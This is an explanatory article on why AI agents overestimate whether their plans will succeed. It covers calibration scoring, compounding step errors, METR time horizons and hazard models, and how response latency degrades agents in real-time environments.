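# Overconfident feasibility estimates in AI agents' plans under execution delays and noise

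## What a feasibility estimate is and how it is scored

A feasibility estimate is a judgement of whether a plan will reach its goal within its limits of time, money or other resources. People make one when they promise a delivery date. An AI agent, here, is a language model that acts in steps through tools, software or a robot and sees the results. It may have to estimate whether a repair to a program will pass its tests, or whether a report will reach a client by five o'clock. Its answer may be yes or no, or a probability. Someone usually acts on that answer. A user who is told "90%" may hand the task over and stop watching, while a low figure is a reason to look for another plan before committing any resources.

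Plans tend to describe each step as if it will work the first time. In practice, tools respond slowly, actions fail, and small delays add up. A feasibility estimate that leaves out these problems will usually be too high. Testing whether agents' estimates leave them out requires specifying exactly what the agent forecast and scoring it against what happened.

### The agent loop, and one plan with a deadline

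Most agents run on the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the version in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agent program sends the model a prompt with instructions, a list of tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final message. The mix of reasoning and acting goes back to *ReAct* (2022), which enlarged the agent's set of possible actions $A$ to $A \cup \mathcal{L}$, where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language, so that the model could also write down a thought between observing and acting.

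The loop stops when the model produces its closing message, but that message doesn't prove the task succeeded. Success has to be checked outside the loop, for example with a test suite, a clock, or the client's inbox. A rollout is one complete attempt, from first step to final outcome.

Suppose at 16:50 a user asks an agent to email the monthly sales report to a client by 17:00. The agent proposes four steps: download the figures (3 minutes), build the report (3 minutes), check the totals (1 minute) and send the email (1 minute). The total is eight minutes, which leaves two to spare. This is a *best-case estimate* because it assumes that every step works the first time and takes as long as planned.

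When the agent runs this plan, the model needs 20 seconds before each action to process the last result and produce the next call. This interval between an observation and the response to it is *response latency*. The first download breaks off after a minute, and the agent has to start it again. This is *execution noise*, a term that covers failed actions, faulty observations and other random departures from the plan. The figures arrive after 4 minutes 40 seconds instead of 3 minutes, and the email leaves 10 minutes 40 seconds after the request, 40 seconds too late. *Slippage* is the gap between planned and actual progress that builds up over the steps. Here it is 1 minute 40 seconds after the download and 2 minutes 40 seconds by the end. The email would still have left on time with only the one-minute delay from the broken download, or with only the 80 seconds of latency in the original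 plan. Longer plans have more steps over which such delays can compound.

### Four questions about a plan

Was the sales-report plan feasible? That depends on which of these someone is asking:

- Does any valid plan exist?
- Does this plan work if nothing goes wrong?
- How likely is this plan to work in practice?
- What will it cost?

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) points out that when a formal language specifies every action, its preconditions and its effects, one program can check a plan and another can prove that no plan exists. This is rarely possible in messier settings. *What Counts as the Same Task?* (2026) gives the example of a plan to download a report and email it. If an administrator disables downloads, the plan may fail, but an approved link-sharing route still delivers the report. The failure shows only that this sequence of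 steps no longer works. Even an exhaustive search that finds no plan rules out success only within the finite model it searched.

Some work uses "feasibility" to mean whether a plan would work if nothing went wrong. *When Planning Fails Despite Correct Execution* (2026) gives its top feasibility score to a coherent plan whose tools and parameters suffice "in principle" for the sub-goal. Such a score is not a probability of success and would be a poor substitute for one. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) compared judged plan quality with results on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text simulator. With the model DeepSeek-V4, sequential plans received the best quality score (2.84) and succeeded 64% of the time, while search-style plans scored 2.53 and succeeded 91% of the time. Task by task, the correlation between quality and success never exceeded 0.181.

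Measuring an agent's chance of success in practice takes repeated runs, and it is easy to confuse whether the agent can ever solve a task with how often it does. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026), a study of agents that use websites, defines the success rate as the product of an achievement rate (the share of tasks that at least one run solves) and a consistency rate (how often runs succeed on those tasks). If an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks at least once, and succeeds in half its runs on those 60, its success rate is 30%. An agent that estimated 60% because it considered only whether the tasks could be solved, when the user meant whether a given attempt would succeed, would be off by a factor of two even if its reasoning about the tasks was correct.

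Feasibility is also separate from the resources a plan uses. A plan can be nearly certain to work and still use more time or money than the result is worth. Under a deadline, though, the two overlap, because time is both a resource and a condition of success. In the sales report example, the rollout failed because the report was late, even though it was correct.

From here on, a feasibility estimate answers the question about practice, with the limits included. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, write it as

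$$P(\text{agent}_M \text{ succeeds on } t \mid \mathcal{I}),$$

where $M$ is the underlying model, $t$ the task and $\mathcal{I}$ the information at hand when someone asks. Before the start, $\mathcal{I}$ might hold the task description alone. Midway it includes a partial record of the work, and at the end the finished product. An estimate made after the work is done is therefore a different test from one made in advance, even if the wording of the question stays the same.

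### Scoring ten forecasts

Scoring a feasibility estimate requires a stated confidence and a verdict on the outcome for each case. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three indicators of a model's confidence: the probabilities it assigns to the words it generates, a figure it states, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These can differ. For a plan, the stated figure is the natural choice, because the probability a model assigns to a sentence does not measure how likely a step such as a download is to succeed.

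Here are ten invented forecasts by one agent, each for a different plan.

| Plan | Forecast | Outcome (1 = success) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The *overconfidence gap* is the mean predicted success rate minus the actual success rate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) uses the same definition. The forecasts average 0.74 and four in ten plans succeeded, so the gap is 0.34.

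*Calibration* asks for more than a correct average. A forecaster is calibrated if, among the plans to which it gives probability $p$, a fraction $p$ succeed. This agent's 0.9s came true three times in four, its 0.7s once in four and its 0.5s never. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses such misses into one number. It sorts $N$ forecasts into bins $B_m$ and averages the distance between success rate and mean forecast, weighting each bin by its size:

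$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{success rate}(B_m) - \text{mean forecast}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

With one bin per stated value, the ECE is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.45 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.34. It equals the overconfidence gap because the errors in all the bins have the same sign. When some estimates are too high and others too low, the errors offset each other in the gap, but they do so in the ECE only if they fall in the same bin. For example, if a forecaster states 0.3 for ten plans and 0.7 for ten more, and half of each group succeeds, two bins give an ECE of 0.2 and one wide bin gives zero. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without its binning rule.

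*Discrimination* means giving higher probabilities to successes than to failures. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that a randomly drawn success had a higher forecast than a randomly drawn failure. AUROC is how often the bet wins, with ties counting half. The ten plans make 4 × 6 = 24 such pairs. The success has the higher forecast in 17 pairs, the same forecast in 6 and a lower one in 1, so AUROC is (17 + 3)/24, or 0.83, compared with 0.5 for a coin flip.

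The *Brier score* is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, averaged over all cases:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2.$$

The agent's Brier score is 0.29, and lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the true probability. This property also makes it a candidate for a training reward.

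The next table compares the agent with a forecaster who knows the average success rate and states 0.4 for every plan. Another row replaces each value the agent stated with the success rate of the plans that received it, so 0.9 becomes 0.75, 0.7 becomes 0.25, and 0.5 becomes 0.

| Forecaster | Overconfidence gap | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 0.29 |
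| Always 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| The agent, relabelled | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every plan the same estimate and so can't show which ones are more likely to work. It still gets a better Brier score than the agent. Its score is always $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})$, where $\bar{y}$ is the average success rate. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), a benchmark of prediction-market questions, uses this value as the baseline that any skilled forecaster must beat. Someone choosing which of the ten plans to run should nevertheless prefer the agent, because it ranks them well. Relabelling the agent's estimates keeps that ranking and removes the exaggeration. The relabelling here uses the plans' known outcomes, but in practice the correction has to come from earlier cases and work on new ones.

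The Brier score combines both qualities. *EpiCaR* (2026) notes that it splits into calibration, resolution and uncertainty. The agent's score is 0.14 − 0.09 + 0.24 = 0.29. The calibration term, 0.14, is the penalty for miscalibration. The resolution term, 0.09, is subtracted because the agent sorted plans into groups with different success rates. The uncertainty term, 0.24, reflects how mixed the outcomes themselves were. For the constant forecaster, the calibration and resolution terms are both zero.

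An agent's estimates can be well calibrated and still barely separate success from failure. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT-5.2-Codex estimate whether code patches by an agent built on the same model were correct, on 100 software tasks with a 35% success rate. The raw estimates had an ECE of 0.42, an AUROC of 0.58 and a Brier score of 0.40. Answering "35%" every time would have given a better Brier score, 0.23. A statistical rescaling reduced the ECE to 0.01 but kept the estimates in the same order, so they separated good patches from bad ones no better than before. The 95% interval for the AUROC, 0.46 to 0.70, included chance. If a study reports only one of these measures, the same agent can look good or bad depending on which one it is.

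### The planning fallacy in people

Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, described a form of overconfidence in human planners called the "planning fallacy", in which people underestimate how long a project will take even when they have often missed earlier schedules. They traced it to an "internal approach", in which the planner thinks through the parts of the current project and ignores how similar projects turned out. For example, a building is finished on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or freak weather. Each of these is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs may be substantial. They argued that adding a "slippage factor" rarely helps enough because the new estimate stays too close to the old one. They proposed starting from the record of similar projects instead, which planners now call reference-class forecasting.

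Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, measured the effect by asking 37 psychology students who were finishing an honours thesis when they would submit it. Their best estimates averaged 33.9 days. Their estimates averaged 27.4 days if everything went as well as possible and 48.6 days if everything went as badly as possible. The 33 students who finished before the records closed took 55.5 days on average. Only 29.7% of the group met their best estimate, and fewer than half met even their worst-case date. Like the agent in the table, the students were too optimistic throughout but ranked well. Their estimates correlated at 0.77 with actual times, so those who expected to take longer generally did.

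Removing the optimism did not make forecasts more accurate in a later experiment by Buehler and colleagues. They had some students connect their past experience with similar assignments to the new one before forecasting. These students underestimated by an average of 0.1 days, against 1.3 in the control group, but their typical error was about the same (1.9 days against 1.8) because they now missed in both directions.

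These experiments on students are a useful source of hypotheses about AI agents. An agent's estimate may also be close to its best case, and a reminder of past failures may or may not change it. But the students' theses had to compete with the rest of their lives, and the explanation depends on people neglecting a past they can remember. An agent in a fresh session may have no record of its earlier rollouts. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, observes that language models have information from their training data about how long tasks take humans, but no access to their own generation speed or to the time that has passed while they generate. Training on human text could still have passed on human optimism, but only tests on agents can show whether it did.

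The human bias also varies. Brunnermeier, Papakonstantinou and Parker (2008), in *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, call it situational and reproduce a review that includes an exception. Students asked how long it would take to buy a stamp, which took a median of 0.7 minutes, overestimated by 174%. Agents also tend to overestimate their own working time. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked three agents how long each of 222 tasks would take them, then timed separate runs with no time limit. The forecasts were too long in 83% of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for Fable 5.1, whereas the planning fallacy would predict forecasts that are too short.

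## How small delays and errors add up over a plan

In the simplest model, a plan has $n$ steps, each step succeeds with probability $p$ regardless of what happened before it, and the plan fails if any step fails. The plan then succeeds with probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$, a 10-step plan succeeds 90% of the time, a 69-step plan half the time and a 200-step plan 13% of the time.

Solving for $n$ gives the length of plan that an agent completes with probability $s$:

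$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

At a step accuracy of $p = 0.99$, a plan can run for about 69 steps before its chance of success falls to $s = 0.5$, and about 10 steps before it falls to $s = 0.9$. Raising $p$ to 0.999 makes both about ten times longer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula to argue that small gains in step accuracy matter more than they seem to.

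The same sensitivity magnifies forecasting errors. Suppose an agent assumes that each of 50 steps is 99% reliable when the true figure is 98%. It would forecast a success rate of 60.5% but achieve 36.4%, so overestimating each step's reliability by one percentage point would make the overall forecast 24 points too high.

### Ten steps and a one-hour deadline

An agent can often repeat a failed step, so the failure delays the plan instead of ruining it. For example, a plan might have ten 5-minute steps that run one after another and a 60-minute deadline. Each attempt fails with probability 0.15, independently of the others. The agent discovers a failure at the end of the 5 minutes and repeats the step. The best-case estimate is 50 minutes, which leaves time for two retries.

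The plan finishes on time if it meets zero, one or two failures:

- With no failures, the probability is $0.85^{10} = 0.197$.
- One failure can happen at any of the ten steps, which gives $10 \times 0.15 \times 0.197 = 0.295$.
- Two failures can happen in 55 ways (45 pairs of different steps, plus ten cases where the same step fails twice), which gives $55 \times 0.15^2 \times 0.197 = 0.244$.

The sum is 0.736, or about 74%. For any number of steps $n$ and permitted retries $r$, the formula is

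$$P(\text{at most } r \text{ retries}) = p^n \sum_{k=0}^{r} \binom{n+k-1}{k}(1-p)^k.$$

With 30 seconds of response latency added to each attempt, ten attempts take 55 minutes, so the best-case estimate still meets the deadline. But a retry takes 5.5 minutes and only 5 are left, so every step has to work the first time. The chance of that is about 20%.

| Retries that fit | Chance of success | Time needed without latency | Time needed with latency |
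|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50 min | 55 min |
| 1 | 49% | 55 min | 60.5 min |
| 2 | 74% | 60 min | 66 min |
| 3 | 88% | 65 min | 71.5 min |
| 4 | 95% | 70 min | 77 min |

Five minutes of total latency lowered the chance of success by 54 points. The loss comes in jumps. Any latency rules out the second retry, because twelve attempts already filled the hour. With up to 27 seconds of latency per attempt, one retry still fits and the chance of success is 49%. At 30 seconds, no retry fits. The decline would be smoother if the attempts varied in length.

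A plan based on the average instead of the best case can still finish late. Without latency, the plan needs 11.8 attempts on average, or 58.8 minutes. That is within the deadline, but the plan still misses it about one time in four. With latency, a 95% chance of success requires 77 minutes, 22 more than the best case. Whether to allow that much time depends on how harmful a late finish would be.

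### Branches, long tails and shared causes

Running steps in parallel saves time, but a step that needs the results of several branches has to wait for the slowest. If three independent branches are each 80% likely to be on time, all three are on time with probability $0.8^3$, or 51%. To raise that to 80%, each branch would need to be on time about 93% of the time. The average delay also grows. If a branch takes 10 minutes with probability 0.8 and 20 minutes otherwise, it takes 12 minutes on average, but the slowest of three takes 14.9 minutes on average.

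Durations also tend to be skewed. A download that usually takes four minutes can finish at most four minutes early, but it can easily finish an hour late. Suppose a step takes 4 minutes nine times in ten and 14 minutes once in ten, for an average of 5 minutes. A planner who adds up the usual durations of ten such steps gets 40 minutes, but only 35% of rollouts would finish that quickly. Adding up the averages instead gives 50 minutes, which is how long the average rollout takes.

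So far each delay has been independent of the others, but a slow server or an expired password can affect many steps at once. A shared cause makes it more likely that parallel branches all finish on time. If one server causes all the delays, the three branches are late together, so all three are on time 80% of the time instead of 51%.

When the steps in a sequence share a cause of failure, very good and very bad rollouts both become more common. Suppose attempts in the ten-step plan fail 5% of the time on good days and 25% on bad days, and the two kinds of day are equally frequent, so the average failure rate is still 15%. With latency included, the chance of meeting the 60-minute deadline rises from 20% to 33%, because the plan often runs without any failure on good days. But a 77-minute deadline, which would give a 95% chance of success if failures were independent at the average rate,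 now gives only 87%. Reaching 95% takes 88 minutes.

### Step accuracy during long executions

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy stays constant from step to step, using a task that is hard only because it is long. The model is given a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running sum. The words serve as the plan, so the model doesn't have to make one. Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families answered directly, without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even for the best model, Qwen3-32B, the chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

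Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers in the model's chat history with a chosen mix of right and wrong ones. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start because the input was longer. The more wrong answers the history contained, the further accuracy fell. They call this *self-conditioning*, meaning that a model becomes more likely to make mistakes after it has already made some. Much larger models, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, lost almost no accuracy to input length over 100 turns but still showed self-conditioning.

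Reasoning models did much better. With "thinking" switched on, Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the earlier answers in their history were all wrong or all correct. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models less likely to continue patterns in their input. Removing the models' earlier reasoning from the history may also have helped. For models without thinking, deleting old turns helped too, but prompting them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

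In a separate test, the researchers measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every addition were equally reliable, GPT-5 would need 99.99% accuracy on each one to reach its result. But a long sum is an easy test, since a model can split it into parts and add them in any order.

Even with reasoning, two smaller open models were less likely to get the same steps right when those steps began a longer task. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning enabled, chains of arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next step. The 48-step chains began with the same 24 steps as the 24-step chains. In the first experiment, the model got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the shorter chains and 573 of 800 runs of the longer ones. With gpt-oss-20b,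 the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower in a 96-step chain than when those steps were the whole task. For both models, the largest part of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens (the units of text a model reads) for Qwen3-8B.

In the same experiment, Qwen3-8B was less reliable in the second half of the long chains than in the first. Its chance of getting all 48 steps right was 49.5 percentage points lower than it would have been if the second 24 steps had been as reliable as the first 24. When Zhao posed the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate fell to that of a short chain.

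An agent that measured its accuracy on a short stretch of work and extrapolated with $p^n$ would therefore be too optimistic about a long one. Restarting from a checked intermediate result could restore some of the lost reliability, if something other than the model can do the checking. None of these experiments included a 2026 frontier model, so the size of the effect in today's best agents is unknown.

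### METR's time horizons and the constant-hazard model

For realistic tasks, the best-known evidence comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR estimates the time each task takes a human expert, mostly by timing contractors on work in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then runs agents on the same tasks and fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

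Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that this curve is the compounding formula again, with minutes of human work in place of steps. A *hazard rate* is the chance of failing in the next moment, given no failure so far. If it is constant, success halves each time the task grows by one 50% horizon, $T_{50}$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

The 50% horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The model also predicts that the 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

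Measured 80% horizons have been shorter than a constant hazard would predict. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was 15 minutes at 80% and 59 minutes at 50%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the prediction given the noise in the data. The forum user tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, relayed METR's figures for GPT-5, which were 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%. That ratio is 0.18, and a constant hazard would have predicted an 80% horizon of 44 minutes.

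Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant-hazard hypothesis in February 2026. New fits to METR's data used the Weibull curve,

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k},$$

where $\lambda$ sets the time scale and $k$ sets the shape. The hazard is constant if $k = 1$ and falls over time if $k < 1$. The estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, compared with 0.37 for humans. A lower $k$ means more success on tasks well beyond the 50% horizon and less on short ones. At four times the horizon, a constant hazard gives a 6% chance of success, while $k = 0.6$ gives 20%.

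A falling failure rate doesn't have to mean that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. If an agent gets through each hour's worth of work with probability 0.9 on half of all tasks and 0.3 on the other half, it succeeds on 60% of one-hour tasks and 45% of two-hour tasks. The failure rate appears to drop from 40% in the first hour to 25% in the second, even though it is constant within every task, because most of the hard tasks fail in the first hour. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and Zhao proved that any Weibull curve with $k$ below 1 can arise from a mix of tasks with constant failure rates.

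### Clustered failures and recovery

Repeated runs suggest that tasks differ a great deal in difficulty. METR reports that on tasks that take a human 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which 83% of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

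Because of this clustering, an agent that answers "50%" for every task near its horizon may be well calibrated, but most of those tasks are close to certain successes or certain failures, and a better forecaster could tell them apart. Clustering also makes retries less useful than the ten-step example implies. Each new attempt in that example had an 85% chance of working, but if an attempt failed because the task is beyond the agent, another will probably fail too.

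Zhao also used the repeated runs to estimate how the hazard changes within a task. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence that it falls. For nine of the ten frontier models in METR's newer data, the basic analysis pointed to a rising hazard. When Zhao kept only the tasks for which METR had timed human workers, the rise was no longer clear for any of the ten. The estimates also assume that the early steps of a long task are as easy as those of a short one, and the arithmetic chains show that this can be false. It is therefore unsettled whether agents become more or less reliable during a task. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe whether any general theory can predict long-run reliability as an open problem.

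An agent that repairs its mistakes can complete longer plans than the $p^n$ formula predicts. If it makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes four out of five of them, only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and the plan length at which it has a 50% chance of success rises from 69 steps to about 346. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, attributes the growth in time horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Recovery takes time, however, so under a deadline some outright failures become delays instead.

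### What the latest horizons imply for a forecast

The original paper found that horizons doubled about every seven months. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, with public models reaching horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

A 50% horizon of 27 hours does not make an agent dependable for a whole working day. With a constant hazard, its 90% horizon would be about 4 hours and its 99% horizon 23 minutes. With a Weibull curve and $k = 0.6$, the 99% horizon would be 84 seconds. Ord notes that the type of curve METR uses fits the data slightly better than the Weibull but gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer, and he calls horizons at this level "deeply uncertain". A user who needs near certainty therefore can't tell from the data whether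 the agent is reliable for minutes or only seconds.

The 50% horizons are uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports METR's estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Over that range, assuming a constant hazard, the chance of completing a four-hour task could be anywhere from 59% to 96%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines errors in the human task times. A systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

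Time horizons are also a poor guide to whether an agent will meet a deadline. They measure a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans, and METR says that agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR also often has to restart runs because the infrastructure or a task breaks. A deployed agent gets no extra time for such failures. If the server goes down five minutes before a client's report is due, the report is late, however long the agent's time horizon.

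## What happens when the world moves while the agent thinks

In the ten-step example, response latency used up the time for retries, but the work stayed the same while the agent was thinking. In many tasks, the situation changes during that time, as when a pedestrian steps into the road or a share price moves. The agent then loses time and also acts on an out-of-date observation, so a choice that was right at the time of the observation may be wrong when it takes effect.

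Most tests of agents leave this problem out because they use a *synchronous environment*, one that changes only when the agent acts. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, describe the loop:

1. The agent observes the current state.
2. It reasons for as long as it needs and picks an action. Nothing else happens in the meantime.
3. The environment applies the action and moves to the next state.

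This suits programming, where files usually stay as they are until the agent edits them. A *real-time environment* moves to its next state at fixed intervals, whether or not the agent has finished:

1. The agent observes the current state and starts to reason.
2. The interval ends.
3. If an action is ready, the environment applies it. Otherwise it applies a default action.
4. The environment moves to the next state, and the loop repeats.

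How much harm a late answer does depends partly on the default, meaning what happens when the agent hasn't answered in time. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built three real-time games with different defaults. In Snake, the snake keeps moving in the same direction and will eventually hit something. In Overcooked, a kitchen game, the cook stands still and only loses time. If the interval between steps is long enough for the agent to finish every time, a real-time environment behaves like a synchronous one.

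### A safe turn that arrives too late

*Action age* is the time from an observation to when the resulting action takes effect. Pan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The World Won't Wait*, distinguish it from response latency, which ends when the agent responds. The two differ when a finished answer has to wait until the game next accepts an action.

In one Snake game, the snake moves once every 667 milliseconds. At tick 201, the model receives the board and chooses to turn left, which is safe from that square. Its response takes 824 milliseconds, so it misses tick 202 and the snake moves one square further down. The turn takes effect at tick 203 and steers the snake into a decoy, which ends the game.

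If the model observed the board exactly at tick 201, the action age was two ticks, or 1,334 milliseconds. A response 160 milliseconds faster would have arrived in time for tick 202 and saved the snake.

*Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that control robots and simulated bodies, recommends reporting the age of the observation each action is based on, because perception, communication and queuing add delay beyond the model's own response latency.

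### The same games, paused and live

Pan and colleagues built RealtimeBench to measure how much such delays hurt performance. It has 180 tasks, 30 in each of six types of game. Models receive a text description of the game and choose from a list of legal actions. The previous control stays active until the next answer arrives. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure progress towards a fixed target, such as 85 pieces of food in Snake.

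The researchers ran the same test tasks both with the game paused during each response and with it running. They compared GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model that took about 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a "decision model" that scores the available choices and took about half a second.

| Game | GPT-6.1-sol, paused | GPT-6.1-sol, live | Jev, paused | Jev, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mario (platform game) | 48.2 | 6.2 | 29.3 | 21.8 |
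| Snake | 42.7 | 0.1 | 39.7 | 15.0 |
| Tetris | 57.1 | 0.0 | 26.7 | 17.7 |
| Temple (avoiding obstacles) | 43.9 | 0.6 | 25.7 | 10.9 |
| River (steering and shooting) | 38.0 | 0.1 | 41.6 | 8.6 |
| Bird (timing wing flaps) | 33.2 | 2.0 | 6.9 | 7.1 |
| Average | 43.9 | 1.5 | 28.3 | 13.5 |

GPT-6.1-sol won five of the six games when they paused while it thought and lost all six when they kept running. Its median response in Snake took 14 seconds, long enough for 21 moves. It collected about 36 pieces of food per game with the clock paused and 0.1 with it running. Jev's average also fell by half. Bird was the exception, possibly because each answer sets a schedule of flaps that continues until the next answer.

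Fast responses did not guarantee a good live score either. Ten decision models had average response times below one second, yet their live scores ranged from 1.65 to 16.62. The best of them, StartLux 27B, was the second slowest.

Rankings also changed in a simulation of disasters. In *Reflex First, Reflect Later* (Zheng, Mao and colleagues, 2025), agents tried to rescue objects from fires, floods and high winds. To account for thinking time, the simulation advanced 30 frames for every second an agent took to decide. Claude 4.6 Sonnet took 9.83 seconds to respond on average, or 295 frames. In the fires, the share of the objects' value that it saved fell from 0.71 when thinking took no simulated time to 0.18 when it did. GPT-3.5, a much older model that took 2.5 seconds on average, fell only from 0.65 to 0.44 and became the best of the language models. A rule-based agent that decided instantly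 scored about the same in both conditions.

Pausing the world while an agent thinks can make the agent look safer than it is, even if it doesn't inflate how often the agent reaches its destination. In *RT-Safe* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), eight models navigated a simulated city with moving pedestrians and vehicles. In the hardest setting, the agents reached their destination on 91.3% of trips with the world paused and 94.1% with it running. But the share of trips without a collision, hazard or traffic violation fell from 19.8% to 0.7%, and collisions rose from 3.3 to 40.7 per trip. About 84% of the collisions in the running world happened while the model was still deciding. The prompts also differed between the two conditions, so the pause may not explain the whole difference.

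The drop is sometimes modest. On *Embodied First Exam* (2026), a set of simulated robot tasks, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 of 54 dynamic tasks with the world paused and 17 in real time, according to results cited in *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*.

### How long to think

Longer reasoning can improve a decision, but it also delays it. Wen and colleagues separated these effects by varying game difficulty and time pressure independently. They measured time in tokens, advancing the game each time the model had generated a set number, so that hardware speed would not affect the results.

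A planning agent, which could reason across several moves, scored 0.92 out of 1 when the game advanced every 32,000 tokens and 0.05 when it advanced every 4,000. A reactive agent, which had to answer before every move, was unaffected by time pressure. But its score fell from 0.89 on easy games to 0.15 on hard ones.

Wen and colleagues then ran the two kinds of reasoning in parallel, in a system called AgileThinker. One model keeps planning while a faster one uses the planner's unfinished reasoning and the latest state to pick an action. AgileThinker's score fell from 0.90 to 0.58 under the same increase in time pressure and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games became harder.

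A further test of the result used a real clock, with one move every six minutes. The planning agent scored 0.12 in Freeway (a road-crossing game), 0.04 in Snake and 0.00 in Overcooked, while AgileThinker scored 0.88, 0.45 and 0.89. Six minutes per move is very slow for a game, so these tests measure the effects of long-winded reasoning more than quick reflexes. The models, DeepSeek V3 and R1, are also well behind today's best.

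An agent can also answer sooner by using a smaller model or storing the model's numbers less precisely. *Win Fast or Lose Slow* (Kang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested both methods in simulated share trading and in the fighting game Street Fighter. Results were best at a middle speed. In the trading test, a 14-billion-parameter model that stored its numbers in 8 bits took 801 milliseconds per decision and earned a daily yield of 23.1%. Using 4 bits in a fifth of its layers cut the time to 713 milliseconds and raised the yield to 26.5%. Using 4 bits in two-fifths of them cut the time to 623 milliseconds, but the yield fell to 12.9%. With three-fifths, the model no longer made usable decisions. The test used a single day's prices for two shares, so the rise and fall in yield is more informative than the exact figures.

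Street Fighter accepts about one action every 200 milliseconds, so a model gains nothing by responding faster than that. A 3-billion-parameter model compressed to respond in 200 milliseconds won 80% of its matches against its full-precision version. When it was compressed further to respond in 178 milliseconds, it won only 12.5%, because the extra compression had damaged its decisions.

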